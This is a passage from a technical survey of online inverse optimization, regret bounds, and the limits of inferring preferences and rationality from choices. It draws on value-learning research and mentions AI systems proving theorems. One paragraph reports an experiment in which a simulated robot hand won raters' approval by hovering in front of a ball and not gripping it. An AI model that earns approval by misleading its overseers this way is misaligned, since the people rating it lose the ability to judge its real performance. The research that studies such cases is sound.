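Both methods need the full list of past cuts. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate that finding the centre of gravity takes on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round. They reached the same d log T bound with an online Newton step, whose work per round does not grow with T. This is a form of gradient descent that takes shorter steps in directions where it has already had many corrections.

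*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, March 2026) gives a simpler version. The estimate is A⁻¹s, where s is the sum of all corrections so far and A is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of the matrices δδᵀ. The estimate can grow to any length because only its direction affects the recommendation.

The regret R is w·s, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

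R² ≤ (wᵀAw)(sᵀA⁻¹s).

The first factor is at most λ plus the sum of the squared losses, which is at most λ + 2R because no loss exceeds 2. The second factor grows slowly, on the order of d log T, because each recommendation is the best option under A⁻¹s, so a correction never points in the same direction as the current estimate. Dividing both sides by R shows that R is of order d log T.

### Menus where single swaps are enough

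With two attributes, the total regret stays below 1 no matter how many choices, T, the agent makes. For more attributes, the question was whether a bound could be independent of T without being exponential in d. Oki and Sakaue (2026) first answered it for one family of menus in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*.

Suppose that, for each menu, the agent must pick a given number of items from those in stock. The agent takes the items with the largest weights, so its choice shows that every item it took has a larger weight than every available item it left. The observer lists these pairs and recommends the top available items in any ranking that agrees with the list. If the recommendation is wrong, the agent's choice adds at least one new pair. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, so the observer makes at most 190 mistakes.

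For d items this gives a bound of order d², which Oki and Sakaue reduce to d log d with a volume argument. The weights that produce a given ranking fill 1/d! of the cube of possible weights. If the observer uses the centre of gravity of the remaining weights as its estimate, each mistake removes at least 37% of the remaining volume, so with 20 items the observer can make at most 92 mistakes.

The same reasoning works for any M-convex menu, where an option is best whenever no single swap of one unit for another would improve it. Another such menu is the set of ways to link all the points of a network without forming a loop.

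### One vote at every level of accuracy

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) gave the first bound of order d for arbitrary menus. It extends the method of Joshi and colleagues for a finite list of candidate reward functions.

With a single tolerance ε, the observer lists enough candidate weight vectors that one of them is always close to w, and gives each candidate some votes. A candidate's votes count toward every option whose value under its weights is within ε of the best on the menu. The observer recommends the option with the most votes and updates the votes after seeing the agent's choice.

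- If a candidate doesn't approve the agent's choice, it loses all its votes.
- If it approves the agent's choice but not the recommendation, its votes double.
- Otherwise its votes stay the same.

The total number of votes never rises, because the recommendation had at least as many votes as the agent's choice. The candidate close to w always approves the agent's choice and rejects any recommendation that loses more than 2ε, so its votes double after every such loss. If N candidates start with equal votes, such losses can happen at most log₂ N times, which is of order d log(1/ε).

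Losses below 2ε can add up to 2εT, and the best choice of ε again gives a bound of order d log T. Dewasurendra removes the log T by putting candidates for every tolerance (a quarter, an eighth and so on) into a single vote, with fewer starting votes for the finer ones. The number of losses above 2^(−j) is then at most of order dj for every j. This bound grows linearly in j while the size of the losses halves at each level, so the total loss is of order d.

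For six attributes, the explicit bound is 61. But the number of candidates grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. The method also doesn't estimate the weights, because the option with the most votes may not be the best under any single weight vector.

### Removing the logarithm cheaply

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gives a method with regret of order d that needs only about d² arithmetic operations and one search of the menu per round. Like the online Newton step, it keeps a matrix H that grows in the directions of past corrections, and it takes shorter steps in those directions when updating the estimate.

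The source of the logarithm is easiest to see with a single weight, where H is a number. In the earlier methods, H grows by a fixed amount per round, so it is roughly proportional to t after t rounds. The regret bound contains the sum of 1/H over all T rounds, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log T. Cai and colleagues make each increase proportional to √H, so H grows like t², and the sum of 1/t² stays finite.

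The explicit bound is about 21d for d attributes, or 125 for six. If the corrections span only k directions, a variant of the method replaces d with k in the bound, up to a constant, and does not require k in advance.

### Why the lower bound is √d

An adversary can always force a regret of order √d. In round i it offers a choice between +1 and −1 unit of attribute i, with none of the other attributes. A coin toss sets each weight to 1/√d or −1/√d. Earlier rounds give no information about the next weight, so the observer is wrong half the time, and each mistake adds 2/√d to the regret. The expected regret after d rounds is therefore √d.

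Dewasurendra's lower bound of order d does not conflict with this, because each weight in that example is 1 or −1, so the weight vector has length √d. Cai and colleagues show that both lower bounds equal √d times the length of the longest possible weight vector. For weight vectors of length at most 1, this left a gap between the lower bound of √d and the upper bound of order d.

Cai and colleagues also prove that the lower bound would still hold if the observer learned the exact size of every loss. The losses occur because the observer must recommend something before the agent has revealed anything about the relevant weight.

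### Matrices in place of candidates

Later in September, Sakaue closed the gap with a method of order √d that replaces Dewasurendra's grid of weight vectors with matrices. In Dewasurendra's vote, coarse tolerances add the most to the bound, because even a rough grid is exponentially large in d.

1. For each level of accuracy k, represent w by a list of products of its entries, such as w₁, w₁w₂ and w₁², scaled so that the list is a vector φ of length 1. The highest degree grows in proportion to 4^k.
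2. For every pair of options x and y, compute a matrix B from the options alone, such that φᵀBφ is positive exactly when the agent prefers y to x.
3. Keep a score matrix for each level, which plays the role of the votes, and use it to compare every pair of options on the menu.
4. Recommend an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no option on the menu beats the recommendation on average. Such probabilities always exist, for the same reason that a player of rock-paper-scissors can always avoid losing on average.
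5. After the agent's choice, update the score matrices with the comparisons between that choice and the options that the observer might have recommended.

The probabilities in step 4 keep an overall measure of the scores from rising, while each loss adds to the score of φ. As with the votes, this limits the total loss. The limit at each level is now the logarithm of the number of products in the list, and this logarithm is small at coarse levels. With 10,000 attributes, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ products of degree up to four, and the natural logarithm of that number is 34. A grid that comes within ½ of every weight vector would need at least 2^10,000 candidates, and the logarithm of that number is about 6,900.

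Level k contributes its logarithm divided by 2^k. The logarithm grows roughly as 4^k until it reaches order d, and much more slowly after that. The contributions therefore rise to about √d and then fall, so their sum is also of order √d.

The explicit bound is 2²¹√d, or about 5 million for six attributes. Since a round loses at most 2, the bound guarantees nothing for about the first 2.6 million rounds. The method shows that a bound of this order is possible, but it isn't practical because the number of times it searches each menu is exponential in d. Sakaue asked whether a polynomial-time method could achieve the same order.

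### Cancelling old steps

In October 2026, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues answered yes in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. They start from Cai and colleagues' method, which never undoes an increase in H. That method must keep each increase small, which makes its result worse by a factor of √d.

Larger permanent increases could make the estimate stall. If every correction pointed the same way, each step would be only 8/9 as long as the one before, and with ten or more attributes the estimate would never reach w. Gupta and colleagues therefore cancel an increase once the estimate has moved a set distance in its direction since they made it, so increases don't keep building up in a direction that keeps producing corrections.

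The method is deterministic, and its regret is at most 13√d, or about 32 for six attributes. A variant takes on the order of d² log T operations per round on average. It is still unknown whether any method can achieve regret of order √d with per-round computation that is polynomial in d and independent of T.

The table lists the bounds for arbitrary menus and an agent that never errs. The last column leaves out the time needed to find the best option on a menu for given weights.

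| Published | Source | Regret | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bärmann and colleagues | √T | d |
| 2021 | Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | Polynomial in d and T |
| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T, or exp(O(d log d)) | Polynomial in d and T |
| 2025 | Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | About d³ |
| August 2026 | Dewasurendra | d | Exponential in d |
| September 2026 | Cai and colleagues | d | d² |
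| September 2026 | Sakaue | √d | Exponential in d |
| October 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | √d | d² log T on average |

AI systems did much of the work behind the last three results. Cogentic, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved Cai and colleagues' main theorem from a single prompt. Colosseum, built on the Gemini 4 base model, produced the whole proof for Gupta and colleagues. Sakaue developed the matrix method in long discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

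The regret is of order √d when the weight vector can be any vector of length at most 1. In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extended the cancelling idea to other sets of weights. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in the heart study, the regret is only of order log d. The adversary's example doesn't work there, because d equal weights that sum to 1 are each only 1/d.

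### When the agent's choice isn't the best

The inequality behind the cutting planes requires only that the agent's choice be at least as good as the recommendation. Cai and colleagues note that their bound therefore holds even if the agent never looks for its best option, as long as regret is measured against what the agent actually chose, which is a weaker standard. By this measure, an agent that accepts every recommendation produces no regret, and the observer learns nothing from it.

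Learning from such an agent is much harder when regret is measured against the best option on the menu. Gollapudi and colleagues study the case where the observer recommends two options and the agent takes anything at least as good as the better one. They construct an example in which the number of options is exponential in d and every method has regret either exponential in d or proportional to T.

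The agent may also choose something worse than the recommendation. Let D be the total utility that the agent loses through its own errors. The bound of Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues from 2025 was of order d log T + √(D d log T), compared with the agent's actual choices. Sakaue's November paper improves this to

√d + d^(1/4) √D,

without knowing D in advance. Suppose an agent with six attributes loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, so that D = 100. The formula gives about 18, ignoring constants. Compared with the best options, the observer's regret would be up to 118, and most of that would come from the agent's own errors.

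Theorists also study choices that an adversary may have corrupted to mislead the observer. If the corruption has total size C, the method of Cai and colleagues has a regret of order d + C, but it needs to know an upper limit on C. Its steps shrink so quickly that the estimate can move only a limited total distance. If false choices use up that distance, the estimate can't recover, and the observer may lose something in every later round. Gupta and colleagues report a regret of order √d + C without needing to know a limit on C, because cancelling old increases lets the steps grow again.

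For M-convex menus, Oki and Sakaue's observer detects corruption by looking for cycles in its list of pairs, much as the GARP test does. When it finds one, it discards the list and starts again. The regret is of order (C + 1)d log d, where C now counts the corrupted rounds.

### What can remain unknown

As the first section showed, losses can stay small while the weights remain unknown. The observer may also never stop making mistakes. In the two-attribute example, an adversary can keep placing the threshold between the observer's estimate and the true weight, so the observer errs in every round even though its total loss is below 1. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves that the number of mistakes is finite under stronger assumptions, namely that the attributes are whole numbers within fixed limits and that a uniform margin separates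 the agent's best option from the rest.

An adversary can save the hard menus for later, as it can under the mistake bound of Amin and colleagues. The observer never sees the size of its losses, so it can't tell how close its total regret is to the bound.

### Guessing a value instead of an option

Lobel and colleagues studied a guessing problem called contextual search, in which an adversary names a direction v and the observer guesses w·v. The observer's loss is the size of the error, but it learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. For example, a seller who sees a product's attributes may have to guess what a customer would pay for it.

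In contextual search, the observer knows the direction v of the cut before it guesses. The method that Gollapudi and colleagues started from expands the knowledge set by a distance matched to the set's thickness in direction v, then picks the guess that cuts the expanded set in half. A recommender can't match the distance this way because the direction of its cut is x − x̂, which depends on the recommendation and on the agent's reply.

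Contextual search also shows that answers with random errors need not ruin a search. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and let κ = 1 − 2p. In 2021 Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider gave a bound on the total error that didn't grow with T, but it was of order d²⁵ for a fixed κ. Sakaue's November paper reduces it to order

√d/κ²,

which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. The observer doesn't need to know κ, and the running time is polynomial. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, κ is 0.5 and the factor 1/κ² is 4. If 45% are wrong, the factor is 100. The cost rises with the error rate in the same way as for repeated questions, but the total stays finite however long the search continues.

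This result requires every answer to have the same chance of being wrong. A logit agent doesn't meet that condition, because its error rate approaches 50% as the guess approaches the true value.

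## Agents whose rationality is unknown, from 2018

Every method so far relies on a known rule linking the agent's preferences to its choices. Usually the rule is that the agent picks its best option. The logit adds random error, and prospect theory adds a particular distortion of probabilities. But people also put things off, overlook options and misjudge their own future tastes, and nobody has a complete list of their mistakes. An observer might therefore hope to learn both the rule and the preferences from the agent's choices.

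*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; NeurIPS 2018) shows that an agent's choices alone can't reveal both its preferences and how rational it is.

### Planners and rewards

A planner is the rule, rational or not, that turns an agent's reward function into behaviour. The observer sees the behaviour and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Every possible reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore rewards and always produce the observed behaviour.

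Suppose an agent can order tea or coffee and always orders tea. At least three readings fit.

| Reading | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Best order on its behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value | Tea |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value | Coffee |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the values | Either |

The recommendation methods from the last section would soon learn to suggest tea, and their regret, measured against the agent's actual choices, would stay small. But if the agent is a minimiser, these methods would keep suggesting the worse drink.

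An observer who assumes nothing about the planner cannot guarantee a better result than tossing a coin would give. Suppose values lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. If the observer orders tea with probability q, its expected loss is 2q when tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, and 2(1 − q) when the values are reversed. At least one of these is always 1 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that extends this result to behaviour over many steps. Whatever the observer does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum.

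### Why more choices don't help

A single task also leaves many reward functions possible when the agent is known to be rational, but Amin and colleagues could narrow them down by adding tasks. Adding tasks doesn't help when the agent's rationality is unknown. Suppose the café adds water, and the agent orders tea whenever it can and coffee when there is no tea. The maximiser could value tea, coffee and water at 2, 1 and 0, and the minimiser could value them at −2, −1 and 0. The habit becomes a list of what to order from each menu. All three explanations still predict the same choice from every menu, including menus the observer hasn't tried.

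The counting argument from the first section relies on different agents sometimes giving different answers. These agents answer every query identically, so the query complexity is infinite. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and even then the observer cannot tell these agents apart.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

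The maximiser seems a simpler explanation than the other two, so a preference for simplicity might be enough to select it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They compare each explanation with the shortest program that produces the behaviour itself.

1. Given any planner and reward function that fit, the short instruction "run the planner on the rewards" produces the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
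2. A short instruction also turns that program into the habit reading. It sets all rewards to zero and has the planner run the program.
3. Another short instruction gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The planner is "greedy", meaning that it takes the highest immediate reward.
4. Reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner seek the lowest reward gives a third pair.

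These three pairs are all within a few bits of the shortest possible. The reversal in step 4 also turns any sensible reading of the agent into one of about the same length with the opposite preferences. The usual way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit. If the reversal takes ten bits, the odds between the two readings start at no more than 1,024 to 1 in either direction, and nothing the agent does can change them.

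Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible reading of a human is longer than the three pairs above, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can predict the prices without dividing them into preference and bias, but a sensible reading has to include that division. People also disagree about the division. When Slovic and Tversky asked which of Allais's choices were rational, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

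This part is a conjecture, and it may fail for simpler agents. The shortest program for a perfect chess player's behaviour may well be the rules of chess and an instruction to win. The sensible reading would then be about as short as the others, so simplicity would still barely distinguish them. The result also depends on the programming language. A language with a one-letter name for the right reading would make that reading the simplest, but its designer would need to know the answer already.

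Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. Counting running time doesn't help, because explaining the behaviour as habit takes no longer to compute than the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs, but it allows a mixture that explains behaviour in some situations as habit and in the rest as greed.

### Assumptions that people share

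People interpret each other's choices all the time and often agree, so they must be using further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and illustrate them with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the last two tens, which is one of 990 possible hands. But Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be taking his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens.

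In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that we could soon find out what Alice wants by watching what she does after she glimpses Bob's cards, but only because we assume she makes the kinds of mistake that humans make. An agent could in principle want to lose to Bob yet act like a money-maximiser in every situation. People never consider this possibility, and they share other assumptions too, such as that drink impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests that the observer learn the assumptions people already use.

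A commenter objected that those assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but argued that an observer can look inside the agent. Two programs with different code might both call in this hand, one because it calculates from the cards that Alice will probably win, and the other because it judges from Bob's manner that she will probably lose. He was assuming that the observer can tell what each part of the code, or of a brain, stands for, and that what an agent labels as better or worse in its own thinking counts as its preference.

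### Models of particular mistakes

Another approach is to model the agent's mistakes explicitly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers with limited attention, who may cross a patch of ice because they haven't noticed it. The paper compares this approach with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes full attention. In the comparison, the standard method starts with the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding cones and parked cars. It can then explain the driving only by adding a reward for crossing ice or by adjusting its estimates of how random and impatient the driver is.

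This approach can work if the observer knows which mistakes are possible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that any list of biases reflects what psychologists have found so far, and that a missing bias would distort the inferred preferences. They suggest narrowing the possibilities by assuming that people make good use of limited time and thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and judged it extremely difficult to put into practice.

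Sometimes an agent's mistake is a false belief about what happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, and raters who thought it was gripping the ball approved. An observer who took these ratings at face value would conclude that the raters liked hovering. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead interpret each rating according to what the rater believed had happened.

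Lang and Forré's rater has a linear utility with weights w and gives the rating w·b, where b lists the attributes that the rater believes are present. Suppose the attributes are grip and damage to the ball. The rater gives a video a 3 if they believe it shows a grip without damage, b = (1, 0), and a 1 if they believe it shows both, b = (1, 1). The weights must then be 3 and −2. If the rater never notices damage, the second entry of b is always 0, and we can't infer its weight from any number of ratings. Lang and Forré prove that if every possible combination of attributes is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed were present, the ratings determine the value of everything that can happen.

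The observer must know b for each video and which attributes matter to the rater. Lang and Forré partly relax this requirement by letting the observer use a broader model. That model must be able to represent every set of values and ratings that the exact model can, and the ratings must still determine the values within it.

### What the agent is good at

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed treating the agent as a program and asking which utility function makes it most reasonable to call the program intelligent. This excludes the minimiser, which gets the worst result by its own standards. It also excludes the habit reading, because no program does better than any other if every outcome has zero utility.

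The greedy reading is harder to exclude, because any agent perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. One way to exclude it is to score each utility function by how unlikely a random program is to do as well as the agent, measured in bits, minus the number of bits needed to describe the function. Suppose a random program has a one in 2^5,000 chance of playing chess as well as the agent, and the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. That goal then scores 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. A utility function that rewards exactly the agent's moves takes about as many bits to describe as a program that makes those moves. A random program is unlikely to make those moves by about the same number of bits, so the score is near zero.

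This approach assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. A smoker who wants to quit but keeps failing might score higher as someone who wants to smoke than as someone who wants to quit. The observer also needs the agent's program or an accurate model of it. Kosoy suggested training the observer on simulated agents with known utility functions. This would work for people only if the simulated agents were similar enough to them.

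### Beliefs and goals

Alice's call fits two combinations of belief and goal, but an observer who knew her belief could infer her goal, or vice versa. The standard gamble uses known probabilities to find an agent's utilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes using known utilities to infer the agent's beliefs.

Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. Treatment A cures type 1 infections with probability a, treatment B cures type 2 infections with probability b, and neither works on the other type. The observer sets the chance α that the infection is type 1 and tells the agent. The agent picks A when αa is greater than (1 − α)b. If it switches from B to A at α = 0.4, then 0.4a = 0.6b, so it believes that A is 1.5 times as effective against type 1 as B is against type 2.

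Richens and Everitt proved that an observer can repeat this trick to recover a whole causal model of which variables affect the agent's utility, and how. The agent must do well under every local change to its environment, including changes that hide some of the facts from it, and its decision must not affect the variables in question. If the agent always responds perfectly, the model is exact, apart from rare cases such as perfect ties. If it loses a little utility each time, the error in the model grows in proportion to the loss.

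A follow-up by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that pursue goals with many steps. An observer can use the agent's policy to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. If the goals consist of n sub-goals in sequence, the error in each estimated probability is of order 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail.

The proof of the causal result assumes that the observer can check the agent's exact policy any number of times. Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled actions the observer would need instead.

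This method fails when the agent's goals are unknown too. If the agent values curing a type 1 patient u times as much as curing a type 2 patient, a switch at α = 0.4 shows only that ua = 1.5b. The agent may have more faith in treatment A or care more about type 1 patients. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that choices between bets can determine both beliefs and utilities, if an outcome is worth the same whatever state of the world leads to it. To use his result here, the observer would have to assume that the agent values a cure equally for both types of patient, without knowing whether it does.

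### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human mistakes will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model does. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study an observer who assumes the agent uses one planner when it actually uses another. The observer finds rewards that would produce the agent's behaviour under the assumed planner. Skalse and Abate ask when those rewards are sure to rank all policies in the same order as the agent's true rewards do.

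If the observer assumes logit choices, misjudging the amount of noise only rescales the inferred rewards, but any other error in the assumption can make them wrong. If the observer only needs to find the agent's best policy, the logit assumption also works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the observer assumes perfect choices, any departure from that assumption can make even the inferred policy wrong.

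These conditions require an exact match, so Skalse and Abate also ask whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the rewards, and find that it can lead to a large one. For example, an agent whose utility for tea exceeds its utility for coffee by 0.001 noise units picks tea 50.025% of the time, while an agent with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time, so a tiny distortion of the first agent's behaviour makes it look like the second. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose behaviour changes continuously with the rewards has this weakness. They add that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which an observer could reasonably exclude.

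A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause large errors. Suppose the agent's factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer might infer rewards that include a bonus of 910 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 910, so it cancels the bonus and the rewards fit the agent's behaviour. At 0.9, the penalty is discounted to 900, so each visit seems to be worth 10 to the agent. Larger bonuses and penalties can make the error arbitrarily large. The same happens if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world. These are worst cases over all rewards that fit, and an observer who looked for small rewards would avoid this particular mistake.

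Villin and colleagues reach a more favourable result under a stronger assumption. If a single reward function close to the true one explains the agent's behaviour in every environment, the learned rewards do about as well in a new environment as the agent would, apart from the usual error from limited data. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of human bias led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced them.

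An observer may also trust the agent's choices in most situations but not in all. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies pairs of options in which a fraction α of situations are unreliable. In those, the agent picks the truly better option with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the observer doesn't know which. If misjudging these situations costs γ, Gaikwad's lower bound on the loss after n queries is

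(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this bound falls to 1% of γ after about 800 queries. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so the formula doesn't imply that the observer needs exponentially many.

However, the example behind the formula implies that the observer's loss stays at γ/2 or more in one of two cases, no matter how many queries it makes. In one case, tea is better and the agent picks the better drink 60% of the time. In the other, coffee is better and the agent picks the better drink 40% of the time. The agent picks tea 60% of the time in both cases, so the observer can never tell them apart.

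Gaikwad also argues that if the observer knew which situations were unreliable, about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries would bring the loss below η. This doesn't follow, because a majority vote in those situations would favour tea in both cases. The observer would also need to know whether the agent tends to pick the better or the worse option, which is the original problem of the maximiser and the minimiser.

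### Agents without a utility function

All of these methods assume that the agent has a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function can represent people's values, partly because people may be unable to compare some options. Suppose someone has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If they valued the two equally, an extra $1,000 a year would make them prefer law. Many people would still have no preference, and no utility function can represent that, because it would have to assign music the same utility as law both with and without the extra money.

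Suppose an agent in the two-attribute example considers any weight between 0.3 and 0.5 reasonable. If it has to pick an option every time, the binary search will still narrow the weight to a tiny interval, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent has a precise weight when it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing utilities as ranges or lists of numbers, which can leave some pairs of options unranked.

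They also argue that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when a question comes up. A person may therefore give different answers in two contexts without either being a mistake. In that case, there may be no fact about which choices belong to the reward function and which to the planner. Armstrong comes close to this view when discussing Alice, where he treats the assumptions people use to interpret one another as part of what defines human values.

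Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards people have agreed on for its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy inferred preferences. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Allocating donor hearts may be such a task, since any policy has to trade life-years against deaths on the waiting list. But participants in the heart study who answered "too close to call" may have found the two outcomes equally good or been unable to compare them. The observer could help separate these cases by slightly improving one outcome and asking again. A participant who found the outcomes equal should now prefer the improved one, while one who couldn't compare them may still have no preference.

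## Agents who respond to being questioned, from 2019

Earlier sections assumed that the agent answers each question as if it were the last. But an agent that knows how the observer uses its answers may gain by choosing a worse option now to get better ones later. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economics experiments, where researchers pay participants according to their choices and tell them how the experiment works.

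### One profitable lie

In the first example, the agent buys bets on two outcomes, and each unit of a bet pays 1 if its outcome occurs. If the agent believes the first outcome has a 30% chance and the second 70%, and it values money linearly, then its utility for a basket of bets is linear with weights 0.3 and 0.7. The observer wants to find these weights.

The agent has 1 to spend in each of two rounds. Each of the two bets costs 1 in the first round. The observer then doubles the relative price of whichever bet the agent bought, to learn how strongly the agent prefers it. At the end, a coin toss decides which round counts.

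| First purchase | Utility | Prices in round two | Second purchase | Utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second bet (honest) | 0.7 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 0.75 units of the second bet | 0.525 | 0.6125 |
| First bet (lie) | 0.3 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.5 units of the second bet | 1.05 | 0.675 |

The agent loses 0.4 in the first round by lying and gains 0.525 in the second. The observer concludes from the lie that the first weight is above 0.5, and the resulting cutting plane permanently excludes the true value of 0.3. The agent can answer every later question honestly without contradicting the lie. A binary search would then converge to 0.5, and the observer would see no inconsistency. Repeating the first question helps with random errors, but it wouldn't help here because the agent would have the same reason to lie each time.

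### Paying for honest answers

Economists often pay participants based on their answer to one question drawn at random. If the observer fixes all the questions in advance, participants do best by answering honestly, because each answer matters only if its own question is drawn. Honesty may not be best when later questions depend on earlier answers, as the bets show.

It also fails in a binary search for what a lottery is worth to the agent. Suppose the observer can offer any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $7 in place of the lottery, and the agent values money linearly and values the lottery at $3. If the agent chooses honestly, the observer offers $4, then $2, then $3, and the agent takes the $4, the lottery and the $3, for an average value of $3.33. If the agent acts as though the lottery were worth $5, the observer offers $4, then $6, then $5, and the agent takes the lottery, the $6 and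 the $5, for an average value of $4.67.

One remedy is for the observer to draw one amount from the whole list of seven, including amounts never offered, and carry out the agent's choice at that amount. The observer needs no extra questions, because the search reveals the lowest amount the agent would accept, which implies a choice at all seven. The agent's answers no longer affect which amounts might be drawn. An honest agent now earns an average of $4.43, while one that pretends the lottery is worth $5 earns $4.29. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1964.

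Echenique and Prasad instead let the agent lie and then correct for it. The observer raises its offer step by step until the agent accepts, then gives the agent either that amount or the lottery. The agent gains nothing by stopping at its true value, so it waits for more. Under some conditions on the utility function, it waits about one step too long, and the observer can subtract that step to estimate the true value. The same payment rule works with binary search, which reduces the number of questions from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

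However, their proof requires early offers to be far more likely to be paid than later ones. With n amounts on the list, the chance that the agent receives the amount it accepted must fall by a factor of more than 2n with each further offer. With ten amounts, that chance is below one in 160,000 by the fifth offer.

If every question asked is equally likely to count, the correction can fail. For example, an agent whose utility for x dollars is √x values a 50–50 lottery between $0 and $1 at $0.25. With small, equal steps, its expected gain from stopping at x is proportional to (√x − ½)/x, which is largest at $1, so it waits until $1. An agent with linear utility values the lottery at $0.50 but also waits until $1, so the observer can't tell the two apart.

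### A scoring rule for many weights

For beliefs about n outcomes, Echenique and Prasad use a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. Under the spherical scoring rule, a forecast β pays β_i/|β| if outcome i occurs. An agent with beliefs α expects a payment of α·β/|β|. Since β/|β| has length 1, this payment is largest when β = α.

1. Pick a random direction whose plane cuts the knowledge set.
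2. Find two forecasts in the knowledge set whose payoffs differ in exactly that direction, and ask the agent which payoffs it prefers.
3. Remove the beliefs that the answer rules out, and repeat.
4. After the last question, pay the agent according to the option it chose.

All the options are vectors of length 1, so no strategy can earn more than the payoffs for an honest forecast. If the agent answers honestly, the knowledge set shrinks until all the forecasts in it have payoff vectors within some small distance λ of the honest forecast's vector. The last option the agent picks is then at most λ²/2 worse than the honest forecast's payoffs, so the agent can gain at most λ²/2 by lying.

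With six outcomes and an error of at most 0.05 (half the sum of the errors in the probabilities), λ is about 0.017. Because the directions are random, it then holds with high probability that a lie gains at most 0.00014, or 1.4 cents if the largest possible payment is $100. With a few more questions, the observer also learns a strategic agent's beliefs to within 0.05. But the agent also loses less than 50 cents by carelessly giving a forecast whose payoff vector is 0.1 from the ideal, so the payment gives it little reason to think hard.

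The number of questions is of order

n^(3/2) log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)),

where τ is the most that a lie may gain. A separate binary search for each probability would take order n log(n/ε), but the agent could manipulate it. Echenique and Prasad describe the difference as subpolynomial, but when the first logarithm is the larger one, the ratio of the two bounds is √n log n. That is about 4 for six outcomes and 46 for a hundred, ignoring constants. It doesn't depend on ε, so greater accuracy doesn't make honesty relatively more expensive.

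The paper also gives a method for more general preferences. The observer lays out a fine grid of options, asks the agent to compare each with the best so far, and gives the agent the winner. Since the agent sees the whole grid whatever it answers, it can't gain by lying. But the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### Agents who look ahead

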